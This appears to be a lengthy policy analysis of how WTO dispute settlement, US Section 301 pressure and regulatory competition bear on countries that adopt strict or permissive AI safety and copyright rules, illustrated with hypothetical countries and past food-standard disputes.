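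The clause may also make governments hesitate to adopt a safeguard if they can never repeal one that turns out to be useless. A country that introduced a $40 million test in 2026 might learn by 2028 that a test costing $5 million works just as well. The last sentence of the clause would let it switch, but it would have to persuade a panel that the two tests gave equal protection. Negotiators could reduce the problem by applying the clause only to the safeguards in the annex and reviewing that list every two years.

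S could more easily get P's consent in exchange for tariff cuts in a free trade agreement than at the WTO, because GATT excuses countries from most-favoured-nation treatment if they remove tariffs on substantially all their trade with each other. Suppose S charges a 10 percent tariff on robots, and P's developer sells 1 billion dollars' worth there each year. Removing the tariff would save 100 million dollars a year in duties, which is more than the 40 million the developer saves by skipping tests. The same offer would not help a developer that sells its model only online, because S charges no tariff on online services.

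## Could a ruling against a permissive country be enforced?

Country S's strongest WTO claim against Country P concerns copyright. Suppose S complains in January 2027 that P's exception for AI training breaches TRIPS and costs S's authors 30 million dollars a year in licence fees. Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO treaty that governs disputes, the two governments must first hold consultations. If they have not settled after 60 days, S can ask for a panel, which normally has three members.

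P can refuse S's first request for a panel. When S asks again, the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, sets up the panel unless every member, including S, opposes it. Brazil reached this stage in November 2026 with a complaint about American tariffs. The United States refused its first request, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

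### How long a case takes

The treaty says that a panel should publish its report within nine months of being set up. Recent cases took much longer, counting from the first complaint:

| Dispute | Complaint | Ruling | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU against Colombia, duties on frozen fries | November 2019 | December 2022, after an appeal | 37 |
| Indonesia against the EU, palm oil biofuel | December 2019 | January 2025 | 61 |
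| EU against China, court orders on patents | February 2022 | July 2025, after an appeal | 41 |
| China against the United States, clean-energy tax credits | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| China against Türkiye, electric vehicles | October 2024 | July 2026 | 21 |

AI developers work much faster than trade dispute panels. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, the same month China complained about the American tax credits. By the time the panel ruled, the company had released Claude 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The EU complained about China's court orders before ChatGPT existed.

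S's complaint could still serve a purpose despite the delay, because it would challenge P's law rather than a particular model, and a ruling would apply to models that developers trained later. But developers in P could train several generations of models on S's books before the ruling.

Delay favours the government defending its law. If S refused P's untested models and waited for P to complain, S could keep refusing them throughout the case. This gives S another reason to refuse P's AI rather than sue over P's rules.

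### Appeals into the void

If the panel ruled against P, P could appeal to the Appellate Body. METI explains that this body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Members' terms began to run out in June 2017, and by December 2019 only one member was left. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints members by consensus, so a single government can block appointments. The first Trump administration blocked them, and Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy.

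The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for the 100th time on 25 September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. It blocked them for the 102nd time on 24 November, when Colombia presented the proposal on behalf of 132 members. American representatives said that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and that the United States had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 (WTO).

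A panel report can't become binding while an appeal is pending, so P could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this in the dispute over its clean-energy tax credits. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". S would have a report in its favor but no WTO permission to retaliate. The Appellate Body left ten appeals unfinished when it stopped work, and by the end of 2024 about 30 were waiting.

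This loophole probably discourages complaints. In *Things Have Changed*, Bown and Mavroidis (2024) report that governments filed fewer disputes in 2022 than in any earlier year, and think appeals into the void must have played a part. But filings have since recovered (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026).

Losing governments do not always use the loophole. In *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, Pahis (2024) catalogues the panel rulings of 2020 to 2022 and finds that some losing governments accepted the result or took their appeal to arbitration. In 2022, for example, Costa Rica accepted a ruling against its restrictions on Mexican avocados.

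S could also pass a law that lets it retaliate anyway. The EU and Britain have both done this for cases in which the loser appeals into the void, according to the law firm Freshfields. The EU's law allows retaliation in services and intellectual property as well as tariffs on goods. P would object that the Dispute Settlement Understanding forbids members to retaliate without WTO authorisation. P could bring its own complaint, but if it won, S could appeal into the void too.

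### The interim appeal arrangement

Nineteen WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body through the *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (MPIA, 2020). Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU) already let two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agreed. MPIA members give that agreement in advance for all their disputes with one another.

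If S and P both belonged to the MPIA, the panel would give them its final report before publishing it. P could then ask the panel to suspend its work and would have 20 days to file an appeal. Three arbitrators, chosen at random from a pool of ten, would hear the appeal and aim to decide it within 90 days. Their award would bind both sides without a vote by the other WTO members, so no government could block it. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023), written after the first award, in the Colombian case, describes the procedure and its innovations. The arbitrators took about eleven weeks in that case and the full 90 days in the EU's patent case against China.

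Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants in March 2026, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Singapore. Cambodia joined in September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026), this brought the total to 62 members, counting the EU's 27 countries separately, with 60.4 percent of world trade. The United States, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had not joined. If S had joined, it could therefore get a binding ruling against Japan's or Singapore's training exceptions, but not against American fair use.

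Even a haven might have a reason to join. Pelc suggests in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* that countries join mainly because they want to bring challenges of their own. P might want a binding ruling against S's refusal to admit P's models, and to get one it would have to accept binding rulings on its own laws.

Governments can also agree to arbitrate appeals in a single dispute, as the EU and Indonesia did in June 2026 over palm oil. P would have little reason to agree after losing before a panel, so S should ask for it at the start of the case. A clause on AI standards in a free trade agreement would avoid the problem, because such agreements usually have their own panels and no appeals.

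### What S could do if it won

Suppose S and P both belong to the MPIA and S wins. If the panel takes 22 months and the appeal three more, S would have a binding ruling in February 2029. P would then have a "reasonable period", which under the treaty's guideline should not exceed 15 months, to change its law. If P ignored the ruling, S could, from May 2030, seek permission to retaliate.

WTO remedies normally don't cover past losses, so P would owe nothing for the 40 months in between. S's authors could never recover the 100 million dollars in licence fees they would have lost.

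P could also make a small change to its law and announce that it had complied. S would then need another panel to decide whether the change was enough. In the frozen fries case, a compliance panel did not expect to finish its report until the third quarter of 2025, more than two and a half years after the EU won, according to *Some MPIA Updates* (2025).

Retaliation means withdrawing trade benefits from the other country, usually by raising tariffs on its goods. The treaty limits retaliation to the level of the harm, and arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. In this case S could block about 30 million dollars' worth of trade a year. If the exception saves P's developer 200 million dollars a year in licence fees to authors around the world, P might decide to accept S's tariffs. Other countries could also complain, but each could retaliate only for its own losses.

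The limit on retaliation tends to be low when the country at fault is small. If P broke a promise about access to its market of one million people, S could lose only a few sales there. If a country with 100 million people broke the same promise, S might lose a hundred times as much trade and could retaliate on that scale. A large exporter also sells many products, so S can target those whose makers have the most influence over their government.

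S would have less to retaliate against if the haven exported little except online AI, since S charges no tariff on chatbot subscriptions. S could instead ask to suspend its obligations on services or intellectual property, as Antigua did in its dispute with the United States. But if the developer earns 5 billion dollars a year, losing 30 million in S would cut its revenue by only 0.6 percent. A small country with ordinary exports is more vulnerable. If P also sold S 30 million dollars' worth of fruit a year, retaliation could end that trade, and the fruit growers would press P's government to change the law.

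Retaliation would be close to useless after an AI incident. Suppose P had promised in a WTO agreement to require safety tests, then exempted a model that criminals used to shut down S's hospitals, causing 50 million dollars of damage. Arbitrators usually measure harm as lost trade or lost licence fees, and the hospitals exported nothing, so the arbitrators might allow S no retaliation, even if patients had died.

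The usual limit on retaliation does not apply to prohibited subsidies. The treaty on subsidies allows "appropriate countermeasures" against them, and in 2002 arbitrators let the European Communities impose up to $4 billion a year in retaliation for the American tax break for exporters. They based the figure on the size of the subsidy rather than on Europe's lost trade. S could therefore threaten P with much more retaliation if P gave its AI developers tax breaks that depended on exporting.

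### Why governments still comply

Even so, governments often change their laws after losing. In April 2026, the EU amended its rules on palm oil biofuel to comply with the ruling Indonesia had won 15 months earlier, according to *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Indonesia had already asked to retaliate, but in June the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration over retaliation so that any dispute about compliance could come first, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). China also says it has withdrawn its policy on patent lawsuits.

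A report can be useful even before it becomes binding. The panel in the electric vehicle case reported in July 2026, and China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked members to delay adopting the report while the two countries look for a settlement. The latest delay runs to 17 December.

Some governments leave rulings unimplemented for decades. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) notes that the Dispute Settlement Body's October agenda included reports on eight rulings that the losing governments had not implemented. One concerned the American copyright exemption for music in bars. By June, the United States had submitted the 246th addendum to its status report on that ruling. Another concerned the EU's approval of genetically modified crops. The EU argues that the ruling does not cover its approval system.

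Eight unheeded rulings are few compared with the more than 640 complaints members have filed since 1995. But many complaints never reached a ruling, and the eight exclude cases that losers appealed to an Appellate Body that can no longer hear them. S should also worry that the eight include the main WTO precedent on copyright exceptions, the subject of S's best claim. The United States could afford to ignore that ruling because the arbitrators valued Europe's loss so low.

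Needing the WTO's help itself would give P a stronger reason to comply than the threat of tariffs. A country whose main industry sells AI abroad depends on foreign markets staying open. If P ignored a ruling on copyright, it would struggle to persuade S to obey a ruling about S's refusal of P's models. This would matter less to P if most of its customers were in countries that did not restrict its AI.

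### Reform talks

In June 2022, WTO members set a goal of restoring a working dispute system by the end of 2024. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, coordinated the talks until his government reportedly dismissed him in February 2024. His successor, Usha Dwarka-Canabady, made some progress, but members missed the deadline. Their views have moved closer only on helping developing countries use the system, and they still differ even on that.

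Ministers reached no consensus on WTO reform at Yaoundé in March 2026, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026). In May, the new chair of the Dispute Settlement Body, Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, announced that he intended to restart talks on reforming dispute settlement (Kanth, 2026, *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks*). By September, members had agreed only that they needed to relearn the system's history and the proposals from earlier rounds of talks.

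An information session in October then dealt with alternatives to litigation, such as mediation, and with making panel reports final. Another in November dealt with developing countries' access. The United States objected in October to the chair's practice of summarising what members had said. It also refuses to let the Appellate Body work while the talks continue, whereas Colombia and the other sponsors argue that the talks are no reason to leave the seats empty.

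Talks on other WTO reforms, including subsidies and decision-making, are separate and aim for a result at the 2028 ministerial conference. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) suggests that negotiators are mostly keeping the discussion going until political conditions allow real progress. Any reform will need consensus, a requirement the African Group strongly defended in a March paper, according to the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). Dispute settlement is therefore unlikely to change much before 2028.

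Of the ideas under discussion, making panel reports final would help S most. P could no longer appeal into the void, and S would get its ruling about three months sooner than under the MPIA. But a single panel would then decide, without appeal, questions that no WTO ruling has addressed, such as whether a training exception passes the three-step test, and panels make mistakes. Without appeals, Panama would have won most of its case against Argentina's tax measures, and the EU would have lost its argument that China's court orders undermined European patents.

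## Do trade disputes push strict countries to loosen their rules?

Critics of the WTO have long argued that it weakens protective rules, because a government that loses a case must change its law or accept retaliation. If they are right, trade law might do more to loosen Country S's AI rules than to tighten Country P's. One way to check is to follow strict rules for some years after another government challenged them. Four disputes over food are useful here, because the stricter side lost at least one ruling in each:

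| Dispute | The rule | Retaliation allowed per year | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EC – Hormones* | EU ban on meat from animals given growth hormones | $116.8 million (US), C$11.3 million (Canada) | Kept, with a new scientific justification |
| *EC – Biotech* | EU delays in approving genetically modified crops, and national bans | None | Approvals resumed under stricter rules |
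| *US – COOL* | American labels showing where livestock was born, raised and slaughtered | C$1.055 billion (Canada), $228 million (Mexico) | Repealed for beef and pork |
| *US – Tuna II* | American conditions for "dolphin-safe" labels | $163 million (Mexico) | Redrafted twice and kept |

### European food rules

The EU bans meat from animals treated with any of six growth hormones, whether the animals are European or foreign. The United States and Canada challenged the ban under the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. The SPS Agreement is stricter than the TBT Agreement in one respect, since it generally requires governments to base their rules on a scientific risk assessment. In 1998, the Appellate Body accepted that the EU could choose its own level of protection but found that the EU's risk assessments did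 not support the ban, according to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*.

The EU missed its May 1999 deadline to comply with the WTO ruling against its ban on hormone-treated beef. The United States then put 100 percent duties on European products, including unrelated ones such as Roquefort cheese. In 2003, the EU amended the ban and said it now complied, but the United States and Canada disagreed (European Commission, *WT/DS48*). A mixed ruling in 2008 let the United States continue its sanctions and the EU keep its ban (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, 2012).

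The EU and the United States settled their dispute over beef hormones in 2009. The EU gave more duty-free access to beef produced without the hormones, and the United States reduced its duties and ended them in 2011. American ranchers exported more beef, but only by raising some cattle to the European standard.

In *EC – Biotech*, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops, although its own law provided for approvals. A panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. It also found that bans in six member countries were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

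The EU had already started approving genetically modified crops again in 2004, after tightening its rules on labelling and tracing them. Canada and Argentina later settled. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008 but then agreed to suspend the request. In 2015, the EU gave its members more freedom to ban the cultivation of these crops, even for reasons unrelated to safety, and more than half of them used it. The complaint may have sped up some approvals, but it probably hasn't led European farmers to grow more of these crops.

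S would be in a better position than the EU was in either case, because the SPS Agreement does not cover tests of chatbots or cars. The necessity tests in the other agreements still require evidence, but not a formal risk assessment.

### American food labels

*US – COOL* is the clearest example of a rule that trade law removed. From 2009, American shops had to tell customers which country their meat came from. Canada and Mexico complained because meatpackers had to keep imported animals apart from American ones, which discouraged them from buying imported animals. In 2012, the Appellate Body accepted that the government could inform shoppers about origin, but held that the rule discriminated against foreign livestock.

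The United States first responded by making the label more detailed. A 2013 rule required it to show where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and stopped packers from mixing meat of different origins. In May 2015 the Appellate Body ruled against that version too. Canada and Mexico asked to retaliate against about $3 billion of trade a year, and on 7 December arbitrators allowed roughly a third of that. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork on 18 December, three days before the WTO formally authorised the retaliation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling*.

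Retaliation was surely a large part of the reason. Canada and Mexico had publicly urged the Senate to act "in order to avoid retaliation" (Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada and Mexico on U.S. Country of Origin Labelling* (2015)). But the rule also had powerful opponents at home, including many packers and retailers. The US Department of Agriculture had estimated that it would cost the industry $2.6 billion in its first year and bring only small benefits.

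The debate over labeling continued after the repeal. Since January 2026, companies may voluntarily label meat "Product of USA" only if the animal was born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. Drovers' *Rollins Promotes Product of USA Label, Announces Support of MCOOL* quotes the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, calling herself a "big supporter" of mandatory labels. In October 2025, a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a bill to restore mandatory labels for beef (Daily Intake's *House bill would reintroduce mandatory country of origin labeling for beef* (2025)).

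The tuna dispute ended differently. American rules deny the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by chasing dolphins and encircling them with nets, a method Mexican boats often use. In 2012, the Appellate Body did not accept Mexico's view that this method was safe for dolphins, but it found that the American rules were not even-handed because they required too little of boats using other methods in other oceans, where dolphins also die.

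The United States could have complied by giving Mexico the label, but it tightened the requirements for everyone else instead. A 2013 amendment required captains in all oceans to certify that they had not killed or seriously injured dolphins. The Appellate Body found in 2015 that the rules still discriminated, so the United States added stricter requirements in March 2016, including on training and record-keeping.

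Mexico asked for the right to retaliate against $472.3 million of trade a year, and an arbitrator allowed $163.23 million (Raja (2017), in *Mexico can retaliate to tune of $163 million in tuna dispute*). In October 2017, WTO panels found that the amended U.S. dolphin-safe tuna rules complied with WTO law (USTR's *In Major Win, U.S. Rights Vindicated After Years of Litigation with Mexico*), and the case closed without any Mexican sanctions (IR Global's *No Mexican Sanctions on U.S. Exports as WTO Ends Dolphin-Safe Tuna Case*).

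### Repeal and redrafting

The tuna case shows that a government can end discrimination by being stricter with those it had favoured. If S lost a case because it had exempted its own universities from safety testing, it could remove the exemption. After *EC – Seal Products*, the EU similarly kept its ban on seal products and narrowed the exemptions that had caused it to lose.

A country may still have to make concessions or spend years redrafting its rule. The EU conceded access to its market to settle the beef dispute, and the United States spent about three years on each new version of its tuna rules, counting the litigation. But hormone-treated beef stayed out of European shops, and tuna caught by encircling dolphins never got the dolphin-safe label. Of the four rules, only COOL was repealed. Its purpose was to distinguish meat by origin, so it was unusually hard to apply without disadvantaging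 foreign livestock. An AI safety test avoids that difficulty if it applies to every model.

A count of rulings can't measure how many protections disappeared, since a government may lose because of one badly drafted exemption. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, calculated in 2015 that governments had succeeded with the general exceptions in only one of 44 attempts, and argued that the exceptions offer little protection. But that tally counts the United States' turtle rules as a loss, even though the United States then redrafted them and successfully defended them against Malaysia.

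Four well-known disputes are also a biased sample. Governments fight longest for the rules they value most, so these disputes probably overstate how often rules survive. When a government cares less about a rule, it may change it after a phone call from a foreign embassy, leaving no ruling for researchers to study.

Negotiated settlements may not last. The German Marshall Fund's *What Mini Trade Deals Tell Us About the Future of US-EU Trade* covers more than 120 agreements between the United States and the EU from 1962 to 2024, and finds that deals designed to manage entrenched regulatory differences are more likely to need amendment, renegotiation or replacement. This seems plausible because such a deal can settle the trade losses without changing either government's belief that its own rules are right.

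### Rules that governments never adopt

Regulatory chill occurs when a government drops, delays or weakens a rule because it fears a legal challenge. The best-known example concerns plain packaging for cigarettes. Australia required it from 2012 and faced complaints at the WTO and a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris under an investment treaty. New Zealand wanted the same rule but announced in 2013 that it might wait for the outcome of the Australian cases. It passed its law in 2016, after Philip Morris's claim had failed. Australia later won at the WTO too. Ireland, Britain and France adopted plain packaging without waiting for the WTO ruling.

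Regulatory chill is hard to measure because researchers have to explain why something did not happen. Suppose officials in a strict country draft ten AI safety duties and the cabinet adopts six. The cabinet may have dropped the other four because they were too expensive, unpopular with industry or badly drafted, or because a trade lawyer warned against them. Several of these reasons may apply to the same duty. Officials' own explanations are only partly reliable, since a minister who gave in to a local company may prefer to blame the WTO.

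Ireland's health warnings on alcohol show how hard it is to isolate the effect of WTO law. In June 2023, the United States, Mexico and the Dominican Republic objected to the labels in the WTO's TBT Committee, and nine other members supported them (WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023)). Ireland had already signed the rules and planned to apply them from May 2026. In 2025, it postponed them to 2028, and ministers cited uncertainty in world trade. But drinks companies had lobbied against the labels for years, and the threat of American tariffs was probably more alarming than a WTO case.

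Researchers could compare countries with similar politics but different exposure to trade complaints, though countries that depend heavily on exports also worry more about costs, which makes the comparison less informative. Researchers must also decide which changes count as harmful. If a trade lawyer persuades S to remove an exemption for its own companies, the threat of a complaint has made the rule fairer and possibly safer.

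AI rules are more vulnerable than most to regulatory chill, in which a government weakens or drops a rule for fear of a trade dispute. No trade panel has decided whether downloadable model weights are goods or services, and a small country may not have the lawyers to judge its own risk. An unsure ministry might drop a testing requirement that it could have defended.

### Complaints about AI rules in WTO committees

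The TBT Committee is where WTO members usually object to one another's product rules before anyone brings a case. A member planning a technical regulation must notify the others and allow time for comments if the rule may significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. Other members can then raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee, which leads to questions and answers but not to a ruling.

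The EU notified its draft AI Act to the committee in November 2021, more than two years before it adopted the law, so foreign governments had a chance to object while the text could still change. Azevedo (2025) uses the Act as a case study of how notifications and international standards might reduce differences between national AI rules.

고 (2026), a Korean trade official, argues in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the WTO's TBT Agreement assumes products are physical goods that stay the same, whereas AI has features of both goods and services and keeps changing. The paper focuses on the assessments that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A toaster needs one approval, but a developer may update an AI model every two weeks. If each significant update required a new assessment, a foreign developer could argue that the procedure was stricter than necessary, even if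 a single assessment would have been lawful.

Members have also objected to European digital rules close to the AI Act. In June 2023, China raised a concern about proposed cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, and no other member was listed as supporting it. Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* reports that members more recently raised new concerns in the Goods Council, the committee's parent body, about the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act and about American investigations and tariffs under Section 301.

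Governments sometimes withdraw rules after discussions in the committee. The United States welcomed Spain's withdrawal of a draft decree on labelling consumer products and India's cancellation of quality rules for some chemicals (Business and Maritime West Africa). Neither example shows that the committee was the cause, because Spain and India also had their own industries and courts to consider. No known change to the AI Act has resulted from a concern raised in the committee.

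### American threats over digital rules

The strongest pressure on strict digital rules has come from outside the WTO. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government impose tariffs and other penalties on countries whose practices it considers "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". American officials make the accusation, judge it and choose the penalty. The target could bring a WTO complaint, but the United States could block a panel's ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

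The penalties can also be much larger than the WTO would allow. The EU sells the United States roughly 500 billion euros of goods a year, so each additional percentage point of tariff on all of them would amount to about 5 billion euros, more than 40 times the yearly retaliation in the hormones dispute.

The Trump administration has objected mostly to three kinds of European rule. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition rules for the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms deal with illegal content. Several European countries also tax the revenue of large digital companies. The administration has objected less to AI rules, although American officials wrote to the European Commission in April 2025 to criticise its planned code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission published the code that July.

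On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. That timing is difficult to explain without US pressure.

South Korea promised in its trade deal with the United States not to discriminate against American companies in digital policy (ITIF (2026)). ITIF, a think tank that supports using Section 301 in such disputes, presented the promise as evidence that the administration understands the problem. American officials still warned Korea in December 2025 that they might investigate if it went ahead with legislation affecting American technology companies, according to Daily Torch (2026), an advocacy site. The United States had opened a Section 301 investigation into Brazil's policies on digital trade and electronic payments in July 2025.

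The EU faced the most explicit threats. In December 2025, USTR named European companies that it might hit with fees or restrictions, including the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and the French AI developer Mistral AI (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). It said it would treat other countries the same way if they pursued an "EU-style strategy" (Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025)). That warning could discourage countries that have not yet written their rules from adopting strict ones, which is the kind of regulatory chill that is hardest to detect.

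In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU on digital rules (The Korea Times, 2026). He also said his office had draft Section 301 actions ready in case negotiations failed (Hubacker, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, 2026). By then, the European Commission had begun to discuss the DMA with the United States, "really for the first time ever," according to Greer (ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026).

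The EU continued to enforce the DMA. On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google 890 million euros for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers. The next day, Trump announced that the United States would investigate the EU, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and declared that the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). As far as is known, no formal notice opening that investigation has followed, and the EU has not reversed the fine.

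The American demand then narrowed. In October, the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). In November, USTR proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods under Section 301, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)). That proposal concerns excess factory capacity in 14 economies, not digital rules (USTR (2026)).

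### What moved the EU?

The EU has delayed and cut parts of its AI Act, and some observers attribute this to American pressure. The timing lends some support to their view. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, three months after the EU and the United States published the terms of their trade deal, and in the same month that American officials publicly linked steel tariffs to European digital rules. European exporters also had reason to avoid a dispute over AI rules. Carmakers, for example, faced a 15 percent tariff and would not have wanted it raised to 25 percent.

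But the European campaign against the AI Act began before the American one. In June 2023, more than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter against the draft. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. In September 2024, before Trump's re-election, Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness criticised the burden of EU technology rules. In July 2025, dozens of companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The bodies writing its technical standards were also behind schedule, so companies would have had to comply with duties that nobody had yet explained in detail.

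The United States threatened to penalise Mistral over European digital rules while the company was lobbying to loosen some of them.

The pattern of changes also suggests domestic causes rather than American threats. The EU changed the AI Act, which European industry complained about most, instead of the DMA, the DSA and digital taxes, which the United States attacked most often. The European Parliament approved the trade deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026 without settling the dispute over the DMA and DSA (Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*).

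American pressure may have worked in less visible ways, such as by making the Commission more cautious about penalties. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion in 2025, so the fine was about 2.5 percent of the roughly $40 billion maximum. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and this fine was larger than the Commission's 2025 DMA fines on Apple and Meta. The evidence does not show whether the Commission would have fined Google more without Trump's threats.

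Pressure from European industry therefore better explains the changes to the AI Act, and the American threats probably increased the industry's influence. Canada's tax shows that such threats can be decisive against a country that depends more on the American market. Country S might be in Canada's position. Suppose it sells the United States 20 billion dollars' worth of goods a year, and its safety test costs American developers 200 million. WTO arbitrators would let the United States retaliate only if the test was unlawful, and only up to the value of the trade its companies had lost. Under Section 301, the United States could threaten a 10 percent tariff on all of S's exports to it, which could cost up to 2 billion dollars a year, even if the test complied with every WTO rule.

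## Does competition between countries weaken or strengthen regulation?

Governments also change their rules in response to what other countries do, even when no country has complained or threatened them. A country that fears losing companies may copy a looser rule from abroad, while one that exports to strict markets may copy a tougher rule. Researchers have looked for both effects in fields such as pollution, labour, privacy and tax.

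### The race to the bottom

Suppose Countries P and S both still require AI safety tests. Each has ten developers, and each developer brings its country 10 million dollars a year in wages and taxes. If only one country drops its test, four developers move there from the other. A country that drops its test also suffers 30 million dollars of damage a year from untested models. The table shows what each country is left with, in millions of dollars a year:

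| | S keeps its test | S drops its test |
|---|---|---|
| **P keeps its test** | P 100, S 100 | P 60, S 110 |
| **P drops its test** | P 110, S 60 | P 70, S 70 |

P does better by dropping its test whatever S does. If S keeps its test, P gets 110 instead of 100, and if S drops it, P gets 70 instead of 60. S faces the same choice, so both countries drop their tests and get 70 each, although each would have got 100 if both had kept them. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) discusses the race to the bottom as a prisoner's dilemma like this one.

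The result depends on how many developers would move. If only two would, P would gain 20 million dollars and suffer 30 million in damage, so it would keep its test. But an AI model can do harm far from where its developer works. If half of the damage from P's untested models occurred in S, P would suffer only 15 million and would drop the test to attract the two developers.

A government might also drop its test because it wrongly believes that developers will move. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, point out that this belief could be enough to start a race. But looser rules are not always worse. If the tests never prevented any damage, both countries would be better off without them.

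### The race to the top

In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel described how competition can spread strict rules, which he called the California effect. California had tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers could not afford to give up such a large market. Many found it cheaper to build all their cars to the Californian standard. About half of Germany's car exports to the United States went to California, so German manufacturers already had the technology. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) reports that they lobbied for similar limits in Europe, where they did not want to compete with cheaper, dirtier cars.

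The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms selling in the EU adopt them elsewhere too. She argues that a jurisdiction can set global standards in this way under five conditions:

- Its market is so large that companies will not leave it.
- It has regulators with the skill and power to enforce its rules.
- It chooses to set strict rules.
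- Its rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers, rather than to capital.
- Companies find it too difficult or expensive to make different versions for different markets.

Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), in *Global Policy Spillovers*, give the example of phone chargers. After a 2022 EU directive required USB-C ports, Apple put them in new iPhones worldwide, without foreign governments having to change any law. Those governments may still copy a strict rule later, partly because companies that already follow it want their local rivals to bear the same costs.

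### Do companies move to escape strict rules?

Lax rules attract business only if companies care enough about the rules to move or to buy from abroad. Economists have tested this mostly with pollution rules, and they call a country whose lax rules attract dirty industries a pollution haven.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Pollution-control costs roughly doubled over that period as a share of the average industry's value added. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in these costs increased an industry's net imports by 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. For the average industry, the effect amounted to about a tenth of the growth in trade.

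Levinson and Taylor offer an explanation for why many earlier studies found no effect. When an industry's dirtiest factories close and imports replace their output, the average cost of pollution control falls among the remaining factories. A simple comparison may then suggest that low costs cause high imports. To correct for such problems, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's costs from the geographic distribution of polluting industries within the United States. This raised their estimate for Mexico from 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

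*The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017), a review of the wider evidence, also found that strict environmental rules have small effects compared with general trends in production. It found that they can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and influence where companies build plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

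Mobility may explain part of this. Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found that the industries with the highest pollution costs tend to be the hardest to move, but that stricter American rules increased imports in polluting industries that could move easily. An AI developer that rents its computers may be easier to move than a steelworks, so the average result for pollution could understate the risk for AI.

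### How researchers trace a government's reasons

Evidence that companies move does not show that governments respond by loosening their rules. To study regulatory diffusion, the spread of a rule from one jurisdiction to others, researchers usually consider four possible causes:

| Cause | Whose rules a government follows | What researchers might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Countries that sell similar products or want the same investors | Similarity of exports |
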